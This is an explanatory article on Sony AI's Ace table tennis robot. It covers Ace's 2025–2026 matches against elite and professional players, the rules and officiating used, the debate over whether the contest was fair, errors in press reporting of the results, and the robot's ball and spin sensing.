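# Sony AI's Ace robot and its matches against professional table tennis players

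## What Ace is and when it played

Ace is a table tennis robot that Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research division, built to compete with highly skilled people. It swings a racket with a mechanical arm, tracks the ball with cameras around the court, and chooses its movements with a neural network trained in simulation. Between April 2025 and April 2026, it played three series of matches in Tokyo. Most of its first opponents were strong non-professionals, but by the end it was playing only professionals, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano.

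Only the first series of matches, played in April 2025, appears in a scientific journal. Project leader Peter Dürr and his colleagues reported it in *Nature* on 22 April 2026. Results of the later matches come from Sony AI itself, which listed them separately in its press release for the study, as progress made after the team had submitted the paper (Sony AI, 2026).

Ace beat the professional Mayuka Taira in December 2025. The player list on the project's web page, Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, lists her as first playing Ace that month, and Dunham, who covered the study for Reuters, dates her defeat to the same month. People often place the match in 2026 or in the Nature study, which does not cover it. The mistake is easy to make because Sony AI's article *Inside Project Ace* (2026), published the same day as the study, opens with Taira at the table "on a recent afternoon"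 and gives no date.

### Points, games and matches

In table tennis, two players hit a light, hollow ball over a net across a table. The table is 2.74 m long and 1.525 m wide, according to Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2026). The serve must bounce on the server's side and then on the opponent's. After that, each player must return the ball so that it lands on the other half of the table. A player who fails to make a good serve or return gives the opponent a point, according to EBSCO's *Table tennis*.

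The International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF) sets the sport's international rules. Its scoring laws, reproduced in Megaspin's *Table Tennis game changed from 21 points to 11 points* (2001), award a game to the first player to reach 11 points, but after 10-10 a player must lead by two points to win. A match is the best of any odd number of games, such as three. Some of Ace's games ended 11-10, which the ITTF laws do not allow, because they used a golden point, a rule under which the next point after 10-10 decides the game.

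Sony AI has not always distinguished between a game and a match. Its blog post of 10 June, *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), dates the "first game against a professional player" to December 2025, meaning Ace's first match win. Ace had already won a game against a professional in April 2025, in a match it lost, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher.

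### Why spin matters

The ball can travel faster than 20 m/s, often reaches the other player in less than a quarter of a second, and can spin at up to 1,000 radians per second, or about 160 turns per second. These figures come from Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, the Sony team's paper on the robot's body.

That much spin changes the ball's path. Topspin, where the top of the ball turns forward, makes the ball dip steeply and then shoot forward off the table. Backspin makes it float, and sidespin bends its path left or right. Spin also affects how the ball leaves the racket, because the rubber grips it. A player who tilts the racket to keep a topspin ball down will hit a backspin ball into the net.

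A player can reach the ball in time, hit it cleanly and still lose the point by misreading the spin. Spin is a large part of what separates good players from very good ones. Sony AI found that the professionals Ace played in 2026 hit the ball about as fast as its opponents in April 2025, but with substantially more spin.

### Elite players, professionals and world rankings

The Nature study uses "elite" for strong players who are not professionals. The five elite players who faced Ace in April 2025 each had over ten years of active play and trained for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Nature Asia. Sony AI describes them as elite university players. The study's two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, play in Japan's professional league.

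Professionals vary widely in skill, and world rankings give a rough idea of how much. The ITTF ranks players on their results in international tournaments, with separate lists for men and women and for singles and doubles. Men and women earn their singles rankings against different opponents, so those rankings can't show how a man compares with a woman. Of the professionals in Sony AI's post on the 2026 matches, Miyuu Kihara was ranked 26th in women's singles that April, and Daito Ono was ranked 357th in men's singles.

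A player's best ranking can also be years old. Hirano reached fifth place in July 2017 and was 31st in the month she played Ace. Maki Shiomi had once been 32nd, Tonin Ryuzaki 99th and Takako Nagao 195th, but none of the three had a ranking in April 2026. They had not necessarily become weak players, since anyone who stops entering international tournaments drops off the list, however well they play. When Sony AI writes of beating "ranked" professionals, it is counting past rankings as well as current ones.

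### The robot and the project behind it

Ace has eight joints. Two slide the arm along and across its end of the court, and the other six rotate within the arm, which holds a racket and a small cup for tossing the ball when it serves. Dürr told Dunham that competitive shots need at least eight joints: three to position the racket, two to angle it, and three for the speed and strength of the shot. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three more sensors measure its spin. During rallies, a neural network called a policy turns this sensor data into the robot's movements. Sony AI trained the policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards for good outcomes, and then ran it on the real arm without further training.

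The project began in 2020, the year Sony AI was founded. Michael Spranger, the division's president, recalls that it started with no staff and no office, and that Dürr was the first person he recruited. The robot first learned to juggle a ball. It then played cooperative rallies, in which a person helps keep the ball going, and later competed against increasingly strong opponents. Competitive play was a big step because an opponent, unlike a cooperative partner, tries to hit balls the robot cannot return.

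Because the fast metal arm could injure people, those who played against early versions wore helmets, pads and glasses. The team dropped some of that gear only as it validated the robot and obtained safety certification. According to Sony AI's project page, the coach Yamato Kawamata has been playing Ace since late 2023, and Victas, a table tennis equipment maker, recruited players for the project.

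### The three series of matches

After April 2025, the team aimed for Ace to beat a world-ranked professional by the time the first results came out in *Nature*, about a year later. The two later series were part of that effort.

| When | Professionals | Elite players | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Minami Ando, Kakeru Sone | Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyuki Igarashi, Akito Saeki, Miyu Sasaki | The Nature study |
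| December 2025 | Mayuka Taira, Kazuhiro Yoshimura | Haruki Maehara, Honoka Nozaki, Akito Saeki, Rui Takenaka | Sony AI |
| 17 February to 21 April 2026 | Takako Nagao, Maki Shiomi, Daito Ono, Shunsuke Okano, Miyuu Kihara, Tonin Ryuzaki, Fumiya Igarashi, Miu Hirano | None | Sony AI |

(Miyuki Igarashi and Fumiya Igarashi are different people.)

The published counts do not always agree with this table. For December 2025, the Sony AI press release gives four opponents, all new to Ace. The player list on the project page has six, because it includes Saeki and Takenaka, who had played Ace before. For 2026, the press release mentions only March and three new professionals, probably Kihara, Ryuzaki and Fumiya Igarashi, who all played on 25 March. Sony AI's June post marks every earlier match that year as an internal assessment, meaning that it was played under competition rules but without outside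 umpires. Hirano's match took place on 21 April, the day before the press release.

The June post lists eight professionals for 2026, but Mukai and colleagues count nine. The ninth may be Seiya Kishikawa, a professional thanked in their acknowledgements who appears in neither the post nor the player list. Or they may have counted Shiomi twice, since she played on two dates.

### Robots before Ace

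Robot table tennis goes back to 1983, when John Billingsley's paper "Robot Ping-Pong" helped start contests between machines. Hundreds of designs followed, which researchers mostly showed in cooperative rallies or tested against beginners and amateurs. Researchers also tended to change the rules and use equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin.

The best result before Ace came from Google DeepMind. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes matches between an industrial arm on two sliding rails and 29 people who had never played against it. A professional coach had graded the players' skill beforehand. The robot played like a decent amateur, winning 13 of the 29 matches. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost to everyone above that level.

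Even that record came under conditions that favored the robot. It could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win a point on the serve itself. If the ball rose above roughly 2 m, out of the cameras' view, nobody scored. Backspin was the robot's great weakness. It returned only about half the balls with moderate backspin and almost none with heavier backspin. The better players worked this out by the second or third game and exploited it.

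In that study, DeepMind's robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, then did worse against the intermediates in the second. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suspect that people needed a game to get used to the robot and the unfamiliar racket. All the professionals of 2026 were also new to Ace, so a similar effect may have helped it. It is hard to know how much, since professionals are, as Dürr says, very good at adapting to an opponent.

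In an email quoted in *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), Billingsley said that he did not want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" and that a person with two eyes stands little chance against a machine with cameras all around the court. This is somewhat persuasive as a complaint about fairness. It explains less well why Ace got further than its predecessors, because DeepMind's robot also used external cameras, with two following the ball and a motion-capture system of 20 more tracking the opponent's racket.

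### Humanoids in 2026

Other groups have been trying to get humanoid robots to play table tennis, which adds the problem of staying upright. On 22 August 2026, AgiBot's full-size humanoid, the Expedition A3, rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing at the opening of the second World Humanoid Robot Games. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) presents this as a showcase and gives no score. The robot had no cameras of its own and tracked the ball entirely through ten motion-capture cameras around the table, eight overhead and two near the net. Two months earlier, according to People's Daily Online's *中国の人型ロボット、卓球の完全自律対戦を実現* (2026), the A3 had become the first full-size two-legged humanoid to complete a table tennis match autonomously.

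Humanoids also played each other at the Beijing games, where table tennis was a competition event for the first time. All twelve teams used the same model of robot, so the results depended largely on software. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2-0 in the final. The Hong Kong team had designed its system around the robot's own cameras, but connected it to motion capture for the competition to measure the ball's position and spin more precisely.

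The humanoids had particular trouble with short balls, because a robot on two legs may hit the table or fall over if it stretches too far towards the net. Ace does not have this problem because its sliding base carries the arm out above the table, so the racket can reach the net.

Later reports from 2026 concern rallies more than matches. In October, *PingpongDuo* (2026) described two humanoids that played as doubles partners and hit more than ten alternating strikes in a row. In November, Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026) showed two robots at a trade fair in Shanghai keeping a rally going for 142 shots. Both robots were trying to prolong the rally rather than win the point, as Ace was in its cooperative stage.

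## The rules, the court and the officials

Sony AI says that Ace's matches followed ITTF rules. It says this about the April 2025 matches in its press release, and about every match the robot has played in *Inside Project Ace*. Dunham (2026) repeated the claim for Reuters. According to Nature Asia, though, the April 2025 matches used the rules of Japan's professional league, the T.League. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* also describes the rules as standard Japanese ones.

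The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The league's collected regulations, *規約・規程集* (2021), cover only the points where the T.League departs from the rules of the ITTF and the Japanese Table Tennis Association (JTTA), the sport's national body. JTTA rules apply to everything else. The league has its own format for team contests, but within a single game the main difference is the scoring.

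### Scoring

In the T.League's regular season, the golden point applies to every game except the decider, the last possible game of a match. A decider starts at 6-6. If the score reaches 10-10, the winner needs a two-point lead, as in any game under ITTF rules.

Ace's matches in 2026 followed neither set of rules exactly. The scores in Sony AI's June post include four games settled by a golden point, but the deciders did not follow the league's rules. A league decider starts at 6-6, so the loser must finish with at least six points, but Ace won one decider 11-0 against Maki Shiomi and another 11-5 against Miyuu Kihara. Fumiya Igarashi also beat Ace 11-10 in a decider that the league would have required him to win by two points.

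| | ITTF laws | T.League regular season, 2021 rules | Ace's matches in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game at 10-10 | Two-point lead needed | Next point wins | Next point wins |
| Start of a deciding game | 0-0 | 6-6 | 0-0 |
| Deciding game at 10-10 | Two-point lead needed | Two-point lead needed | Next point wins |
| Length of a singles match | Any odd number of games | Best of five | Best of three |

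Sony AI calls this mixture "official competition rules". Playing this way is not irregular, since the ITTF's *Regulations for International Competitions* (2026) let the organizer of an invitation tournament set its own rules. But saying that the matches followed ITTF rules without mentioning the exception is inaccurate. Based on Nature Asia's description, the golden point probably applied in April 2025 too.

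The golden point slightly helps the weaker player. A player who wins 55% of points, whoever is serving, wins 55% of golden points but would win about 60% of games that continued from 10-10 to a two-point lead. Ace won two of its four golden points in 2026, so the rule did not change its record in either direction. Igarashi won one match against Ace on a golden point, and Ace won the first game of their other match the same way.

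The short matches probably mattered more. According to USA Table Tennis' *Basic Rules of Table Tennis*, competition matches are normally best of five or seven games, and best of three is for social play. A shorter match leaves more to luck and gives a player less time to work out an unfamiliar opponent. Sony AI partly made up for this by having each professional play Ace in two to four matches on the same day.

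The matches may also have departed from the ITTF law that players change ends after every game, because Ace slides on a base at one end of the court and its opponents presumably stayed at the other. This should make little difference on an indoor court with even lighting.

### A serve without a free hand

Ace fits the rules least well when it serves. Under the ITTF laws, as reproduced by Table Tennis England, the server starts with the ball resting on the open palm of the hand not holding the racket. The server then throws it almost straight up, without spin, so that it rises at least 16 cm, and hits it on the way down. Until the server hits it, the ball must stay above the level of the table, behind the end line and in the receiver's view.

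Ace has only one arm, so it serves by tossing the ball from its cup and then hitting it with the same arm. Sony AI calls these "one-armed serves". The arm has to move quickly, because a ball tossed 16 cm returns to its starting height in a little over a third of a second. A higher toss gives the arm more time. A human server can prepare the stroke with one hand while tossing the ball with the other.

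Ace serves from a cup rather than an open palm, so it cannot follow the law exactly. The closest thing to an exemption is a provision that the umpire may relax the requirements when a physical disability prevents a player from serving correctly. The provision concerns people, but a one-armed robot is in much the same position as a one-armed player, and an umpire could reasonably treat them alike.

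The umpires evidently accepted the cup, since an illegal serve gives the point to the receiver and Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players in April 2025, according to Sony AI's press release. Sony AI does not say in that release or in its June post whether the umpires relied on the disability provision to allow the cup, or whether they held Ace to the other requirements, such as the 16 cm toss. It says only that the umpires ensured that all rules were followed.

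Playing under T.League rules would not have solved the problem. The league has no serving rule of its own, so JTTA rules apply.

### The court and equipment

Sony built what O'Brien describes as an Olympic-sized court at its Tokyo headquarters. Dürr told him the aim was to give the athletes a "level playing field" with the robot. O'Brien does not give the court's measurements, but ITTF regulations require a playing space at least 14 m long, 7 m wide and 5 m high. The table takes up less than 3 m of the length. Players need the remaining space because they often move well back from the table to return fast topspin shots, and a small laboratory would not have room for this.

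Victas, the equipment maker that recruited players for the project, also helped set up the playing environment. Sony AI says the table, ball and serve all met ITTF requirements. This claim oversimplifies the serve, as the cup shows, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it for the table or the ball.

The standard ball is 40 mm across, weighs 2.7 g and is made of matt white or orange plastic. O'Brien reports that Ace measured spin by tracking the ball's printed logo. A camera needs some visible mark to do this, because a plain ball looks the same however it turns. Competition balls normally carry a maker's mark, so Ace did not need a special ball. Human players can see the mark too, but it blurs at high spin rates.

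The laws are stricter about rackets. Natural wood must make up at least 85% of the blade's thickness. The rubber on each side has a maximum thickness, and one side must be black and the other a bright color. Before a match, players must let their opponent and the umpire examine the racket. In its April articles, Sony AI says little about Ace's racket except that it sits at the end of the arm. It does not name the blade or the rubber, and the rubber affects how much spin a player can produce.

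The early helmets and pads would also have differed from normal competition wear, which is a shirt, shorts or a skirt, and shoes. A caption in *Inside Project Ace* implies that players stopped wearing any protective gear once the team had validated Ace, but Spranger says only that the team could remove some of it.

### Who officiated

An ITTF match has an umpire and an assistant umpire, who sit facing each other on opposite sides of the table. Either may rule a serve illegal or decide that it touched the net. The assistant also judges whether a ball has hit the edge of the table on the assistant's side. Ace's April 2025 matches had the usual two officials, both from the JTTA, according to O'Brien.

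The officiating of the December 2025 matches is less well documented. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* includes photographs of Mayuka Taira playing Ace and, alongside them, one of an official referee monitoring "a match in Tokyo". This suggests that her match had an official, but the caption does not identify the match.

Sony AI contradicts itself about who umpired the 2026 matches. In its June post, it says that four JTTA-licensed umpires, Yuko Sakagishi, Michiko Yamaguchi, Miho Seki and Sachiko Maeda, officiated all the matches, but in a footnote to the results it says that the matches played from 17 February to 18 March were internal assessments with no external umpires. The footnote is probably correct, because it is more specific and less flattering to Sony AI.

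| Date in 2026 | Opponents | Matches | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Takako Nagao | 3 | No |
| 26 February | Maki Shiomi | 4 | No |
| 4 March | Daito Ono | 3 | No |
| 18 March | Maki Shiomi, Shunsuke Okano | 4 | No |
| 25 March | Miyuu Kihara, Tonin Ryuzaki, Fumiya Igarashi | 8 | Yes |
| 21 April | Miu Hirano | 2 | Yes |

Fourteen of the 24 matches had no outside umpire, and Sony AI does not say who called the points in them. Most points in table tennis are obvious to everyone present, and a professional would probably object to a bad call. The serve is a bigger concern, because Ace can win points directly from it and somebody has to judge whether an unusual toss is acceptable.

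The results show no sign that the lack of umpires helped Ace. It won ten of the 14 internal matches and seven of the ten umpired ones, about 70% in both cases. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but Ace beat all four of its umpired opponents at least once, including the two best-known players, Kihara and Hirano.

### Was the contest fair?

John Billingsley's complaint about "sledgehammer techniques" is mainly about Ace's senses, while Spranger, whom O'Brien also quotes, defends the robot by discussing its physical abilities. He says a superhuman table tennis machine would be very easy to build, for example one that sucked in the ball and fired it back too fast for anyone to return. Sony AI instead tried to keep Ace's speed, reach and performance comparable to those of a skilled athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week, so the robot would have to win through decisions,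 tactics and, to some extent, skill.

He is right about the speed of Ace's shots. In April 2025, its fastest shot reached 16.4 m/s, and it returned opponents' shots of up to 19.6 m/s, according to Science Japan's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026). Sony AI's project page gives the higher figure in a way that could easily be mistaken for the speed of Ace's own shots. By 2026, Ace hit about as fast as the professionals it played but still could not match their heaviest spin, so it was not simply overpowering them.

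Spranger's claim about reach is harder to check. In *Inside Project Ace*, Sony AI says that the arm has "human-level reach and acceleration", but gives no measurements. The hardware also changed after the April 2025 matches, when the team made the robot's base lighter and gave two joints stronger motors, specifically to beat professionals. Hirano said that Ace's movements were incredibly fast, and that wherever she played the ball, it seemed to be waiting there already. That could be because the arm moves quickly, the robot reacts early, or both.

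The figures clearly support Billingsley on reaction time. Sony AI puts the delay between sensing and acting at 20.2 milliseconds for Ace and roughly 230 milliseconds for an elite player. Without air resistance, a ball moving at 20 m/s would travel about 40 cm before Ace reacted and 4.6 m, much more than the length of the table, before the player did.

People can play at this speed only because they guess the shot from the opponent's body and racket and start preparing before the opponent hits the ball. According to Sony AI, Ace tracks only the ball, so it lacks those early clues. But it needs them much less, because it can measure the ball's path and spin after the shot and still have time to respond. Dürr told Dunham that Ace has a "superhuman ability" to read spin and superhuman reaction time.

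Ace's opponents also lose some of the clues they normally rely on. Taira told Sony AI that the robot shows no emotion, so she could not sense which shots it disliked. This would be true of almost any robot, even one with fewer cameras.

Ace sees through cameras placed around the court, and a human player could not get similar help in an ordinary match. The ITTF regulations let players take advice between rallies but not during them, so a courtside system that told a player the ball's spin during a rally would presumably break the rules. Sony AI could fairly reply that the cameras are Ace's eyes, not its advisers, but a human player can see the ball from only one position at a time.

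So Spranger and Billingsley are largely talking about different things. Sony AI avoided an unfair advantage in how hard Ace could hit, but accepted a very large one in how well it could see and how soon it could react. The wins still mean something, because a robot that knows exactly where the ball is and how it is spinning must also get the racket there and play a good shot. But the advantage in seeing and reacting weakens Spranger's suggestion that Ace has to win through decisions and tactics. Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, says the work in the Nature study was mostly about skill, the immediate control of each shot, and that both tactics and strategy still had room for improvement.

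## The April 2025 matches and how the Nature study reported them

In April 2025, Ace played one match against each of five elite players and two professionals. It beat three of the elite players and lost to both professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone.

### The opponents

According to the player list on Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* page, both professionals and three of the five elite players, Riki Abe, Miyuki Igarashi and Miyu Sasaki, were playing Ace for the first time. Of the other two, Mizuki Akagawa had played it before, and Sony AI does not say whether Akito Saeki had. So at least five of the seven players had little chance to prepare for an unusual opponent, which may have helped Ace.

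SlashGear reports that the study required its elite players to have competed in regional or national championships in Japan, while Science Japan says all five had played in national tournaments.

Ace also played matches that the study's totals probably leave out. In its player list, Sony AI mentions "assessments" in April 2025 besides the tournament and says Sasaki later returned for multiple matches, but it gives no results for the assessments or the later matches. There is no sign that the team picked the matches that made Ace look best, since the published ones include two defeats by professionals.

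### Working out the match scores

Ace won seven of its 13 games against the elite players and one of its seven games against the professionals, according to Science Japan. Neither Science Japan nor Sony AI gives individual match scores or names the three elite players who lost. But a match ends as soon as one side has won a majority of the possible games, so readers can work out the match scores from the totals, though not which opponent each score belongs to.

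Ace won one of its seven games against the professionals, Ando and Sone, who won the other six between them. If both matches had the same format, they were best of five and each professional won three games. Ace would then have lost one match 3-1 and the other 3-0.

The elite matches must have been best of three. Ace won three matches but only seven games, so a match win can't have required three games, which would have meant at least nine in total. Nor can it have required just one, because the five matches would then have had five games in total, not 13.

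Ace won seven games against the elite players, six of them in the three matches it won. It won the seventh in one of its two losses, so it lost those matches 2-1 and 2-0. The elite players won six games, four of them in the two matches they won. Two different players must have won the other two games, because a player can take only one game in a losing best-of-three match. Ace therefore won two matches 2-1 and one 2-0.

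| Opponents | Format | Matches won by Ace | Games won by Ace | Match scores, Ace's games first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | Best of three | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 | 2-0, 2-1, 2-1, 1-2, 0-2 |
| Two professionals | Best of five | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 | 1-3, 0-3 |
| All seven | | 3 of 7 | 8 of 20 | |

ScienceAlert gives the same two formats, and Kyodo News' *AI robot beats elite table tennis players* also has the professionals playing best of five.

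### How close the matches were

Three of the five elite matches went to a deciding third game, and Ace won two of them. With slightly different luck, it could have won four of the five matches or only one. If the team followed the T.League's rule of starting deciding games at 6-6, a few points decided each of these matches.

Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. If it had been exactly as good as they were, it would have had a 50% chance of winning at least three. The results are therefore good evidence that Ace could compete at their level, but weak evidence that it was the better player.

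Each person played only one counted match, so there were no others to offset a bad day. Guilherme Jorge Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, told Sony AI that a human player's warm-up, fatigue and confidence can all meaningfully affect a result.

The professionals' advantage is harder to attribute to luck. If Ace had been as likely to win a game against them as against the elite players, about 54%, it would have had only about a 4% chance of winning no more than one game across two best-of-five matches. This rough calculation treats every game as independent and takes the 54% from just 13 games, but it suggests that Ando and Sone were too good for the robot.

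The professionals would have beaten Ace even if the matches had been best of three instead of best of five, although longer matches generally favor the stronger player. In the match that Ace lost 3-1, the professional won the fourth game and so must have won two of the first three. The other professional won the first two games.

### What the study claimed

*Nature* put the study on its cover. The study's title, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, mentions only elite players, as does the main claim in its abstract. In that claim, as quoted in BroBible's *An AI-Powered Robot Can Now Beat The World's Best Human Table Tennis Players*, Dürr and his colleagues call Ace, to their knowledge, the first real-world autonomous system "competitive with elite human table tennis players".

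Ace beat three elite players, lost to two others, and won barely more than half the games, so "competitive" describes the results better than "outplaying". The study's title is accurate only if it means that Ace can beat elite players, not that it usually does.

All of Ace's match victories were over elite players, and the study reports both defeats by professionals. Another sentence in the abstract, quoted in the blog post *This Ping Pong Robot Can Beat Elite Human Players*, is easier to misread: after matches against "elite and professional players", Ace "achieved several victories". A reader could reasonably conclude that it had beaten some of each.

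Dürr and his colleagues also make a broader claim, which Kyodo News quotes, that Ace demonstrates for the first time, to their knowledge, that AI can outperform human athletes in interactive games of physical skill. Google DeepMind's robot had already beaten people, but only beginners and intermediate players, and under modified rules. The new claim therefore depends on the words "human athletes" and on Ace's use of ordinary equipment and rules. A few match wins are enough to support it, because it says only that AI can outperform athletes.

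The study is more speculative about uses outside sport, suggesting that similar techniques could work in manufacturing and service robotics, where machines also have to react quickly to people. The matches did not test this, since Ace only had to follow one small ball of known size and weight on a court that Sony had surrounded with cameras. A factory could perhaps arrange something similar around a workstation, but a robot helping in someone's home would have to handle far more kinds of objects with far less equipment.

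### How Sony AI presented the results

Sony AI's press release goes further than the study, calling Ace competitive with "elite and professional-level" players. Ace won only one of its seven games against professionals, which is weak evidence for the professional-level claim. The release reports the three wins over elite players and "competitive performances in the remaining matches", but does not mention that Ace lost all of those remaining matches or that two of them were against the professionals.

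The same day, in *Inside Project Ace*, Sony AI wrote that the research published in *Nature* introduced a system capable of beating both elite and professional players. Ace could beat professionals by then, but the robot in the study could not. The project page has the same problem, because it introduces the *Nature* research and then, a few lines later, lists a win over a professional among Ace's achievements.

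Sony AI was more direct in its June post, writing that in April 2025 "we were unable to outplay professional players". By June, it had better results to report.

### The year between the matches and the paper

The study appeared on 22 April 2026, a year after the matches. SlashGear attributes the delay to peer review, which often takes months. The team kept improving the robot during the review.

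As a result, the public learned on the same day that professionals had beaten Ace and that Ace had beaten professionals. These results involved different versions of the robot. Peter Stone said the version in the paper was still not hitting the ball as hard or with as much spin as people do, "but now it is".

The press release reports the two sets of results separately, but it misleadingly lists the matches of December 2025 and March 2026 under the heading "Continued Progress Following Publication". Those matches took place before publication.

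### What outside researchers made of it

Alongside the study, *Nature* published a commentary by the researchers Ribeiro and Colombini titled "Robot can beat elite players at table tennis". Its title, like the study's, mentions only elite players. Ribeiro and Colombini see the results as evidence that autonomous systems can handle complex, fast and interactive physical tasks. Their conclusion is about the kind of task Ace can do, so it would hold even if the robot had won one fewer match.

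Walia (2026), an engineer at Nottingham Trent University, pays more attention to Ace's defeats in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. Walia says the professionals exploited Ace's limited reach and speed, and its trouble with extreme or highly deceptive shots. If so, the weakness was at least partly physical. Ace could see the ball better than any person and still not reach it in time or hit a strong enough return. This fits Stone's comments on the robot's power and spin.

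The professionals may also have found Ace's weaknesses during play, a problem that Dürr told Dunham his team was still working on. Both professional matches lasted at least three games, so Ando and Sone had time to look for weaknesses. The match scores alone are not enough to determine whether they found any or were better from the start.

Walia is impressed by how little the team simplified the game. Earlier robots such as Forpheus, built by the Japanese company Omron, relied on controlled ball launchers, restricted movement or ignored spin. Ace's opponents could play any shot. Walia also thinks Ace points to a future where robots work safely beside people in shared spaces. The matches are weak evidence for this, because Ace and its opponents stood at opposite ends of a table. Reacting quickly to a ball is useful preparation for reacting quickly to a person, but a mistake near a person could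 cause an injury rather than just a lost point.

The most enthusiastic reaction, reported in the study itself, came from Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics. He said that nobody else could have made one of Ace's shots and that he had not thought it possible, but having seen it, he believed a human might be able to do it too. Walia writes that Nakamura played against the robot, but O'Brien and Nature Asia both say he was watching. His remark is high praise for one shot, not an assessment of Ace's overall ability.

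### Mistakes in the press

Many reports got the results right, including Dunham's and Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players*, which reported that Ace won one game against a professional but lost both matches.

Others confused games with matches. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people often call a whole match a game, as Kyodo News does when it writes of "best-of-five games". Several of the totals are also the same. Ace played seven matches against seven opponents, won seven games against the elite players and played seven games against the professionals.

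Bezmalinović reports in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* that Ace won one of seven matches against professionals. Ace played only two matches against them, with seven games in total. This is a serious error because it credits Ace with a match win over a professional eight months before its first.

The Independent published two short items with different mistakes. *AI-powered robot successfully outplays professional table tennis opponents* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against professionals and lost only two games. Those five opponents were the elite players, and Ace lost two matches and six games to them. It lost 12 games in the whole series. *Robot beats elite table tennis players at their own game* (2026) correctly describes the five as elite players but reports that Ace lost two games to professionals. Ace lost two matches and six games to the professionals.

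Some reports did not make clear that Ando and Sone had beaten Ace. O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, names them as professionals who played Ace but does not give the result. ClickOnDetroit ran his story under the headline *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*, which makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that they lost. The headline was defensible on the day, since Sony AI had just announced Ace's later wins, but nothing in the study supports it.

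The word "elite" also caused confusion, because it usually describes the best athletes in the world, but the study used it for the weaker of its two groups of players. BroBible's headline described the robot as beating the world's best. ScienceAlert's article opens by saying that Ace can beat some of the world's top players, although it later gives the correct totals and calls the five players in that group "elite amateur players". Stone made no such claim. "Some people are still better than this system," he said on the day of publication, when Ace was already much stronger than it had been in April 2025.

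Kyodo News instead understated Ace's ability, describing it as "still unable to defeat professional athletes". That was a fair summary of the study, but it had been out of date since December.

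## How Ace plays a point and what changed before the 2026 matches

While the ball is in the air, Ace repeatedly measures the ball's position and spin and updates its stroke to meet it, so the robot can correct a swing that has already begun. For serves, however, Ace picks a complete movement from a library and carries it out without adjustment.

### Finding the ball

Ace's nine cameras each take 200 pictures a second. Software finds the ball in each picture by its color and shape, then combines the views to calculate its position in three dimensions. This position is accurate to about 3 mm in a space 14 m long, 7 m wide and 5 m high, according to the Sony team's paper on measuring spin, *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026).

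A series of positions gives the ball's speed and direction, but Ace measures spin directly, from the logo on the ball. Spin bends the ball's path, so in principle the positions could also give the spin. But this method needs extremely accurate positions and reveals little about the axis of the spin. The bend also takes time to show, and Ace has very little time.

Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026) write in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* that the system can also track the opponent's body and racket. Dürr describes the policy as working from the ball's position and spin, so Ace probably does not use this tracking to predict shots.

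### Reading the spin

Fast spin is hard to measure with an ordinary camera. The ball's logo blurs, and the ball can turn so far between pictures that even the direction of spin is ambiguous. At 200 pictures a second, a ball spinning 160 times a second turns 288 degrees between pictures, which looks the same as turning 72 degrees the other way.

Ace instead uses three event-based sensors. Each pixel sends a signal only when the brightness changes, and it can time that change to within microseconds. As the ball spins, the edges of its logo produce a series of these signals.

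The ball's flight would also leave a trail, which could obscure the one from its spin. Each sensor therefore has a telephoto lens and two small moving mirrors that keep the ball centered in its view. The view is only about 1.8 degrees wide, or 9 cm at 3 m, so the mirrors have to follow the 4 cm ball closely. They can make a small correction in 0.4 milliseconds, and the lens refocuses in about 3 milliseconds.

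A neural network then uses the last 15 milliseconds of signals to estimate the spin and how uncertain that estimate is. A second program checks the spin rate by trying many possible rates at once. For each rate, it shifts the signals back to where they would have been if the ball had not turned. Only the right rate gives a sharp image of the logo. The system produces up to 750 estimates a second, with a delay of about 3 milliseconds.

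Hu and colleagues report an average error of 8.8% in the spin rate and 6.4 degrees in the axis. These figures cover only the half of the estimates with the lowest uncertainty, and they come from a comparison with the team's own slower method, not an independent measurement. The slower method seems reliable, since it was off by only 1.2% and 1.5 degrees on balls turned by a motor. The network's errors grew at high spin rates, probably because it had few training examples there.

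In 2.2% of 2,642 ball flights across seven elite-level matches, the logo was turned out of view for more than half of the flight. Having three sensors in different places helps because Ace can use whichever estimate is least uncertain. Ace also assumes that the spin stays constant until the ball next touches something, so a good reading early in the flight remains useful.

### From measurement to stroke

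Ace has a delay of 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 milliseconds for an elite player. Locating the ball takes about half of Ace's delay, 10.2 milliseconds according to Sony AI's project page. Another part comes from the motors. Mukai and colleagues found that the arm lags behind its commands by just under 6 milliseconds, which would leave about 4 milliseconds for everything else, including the policy's calculations.

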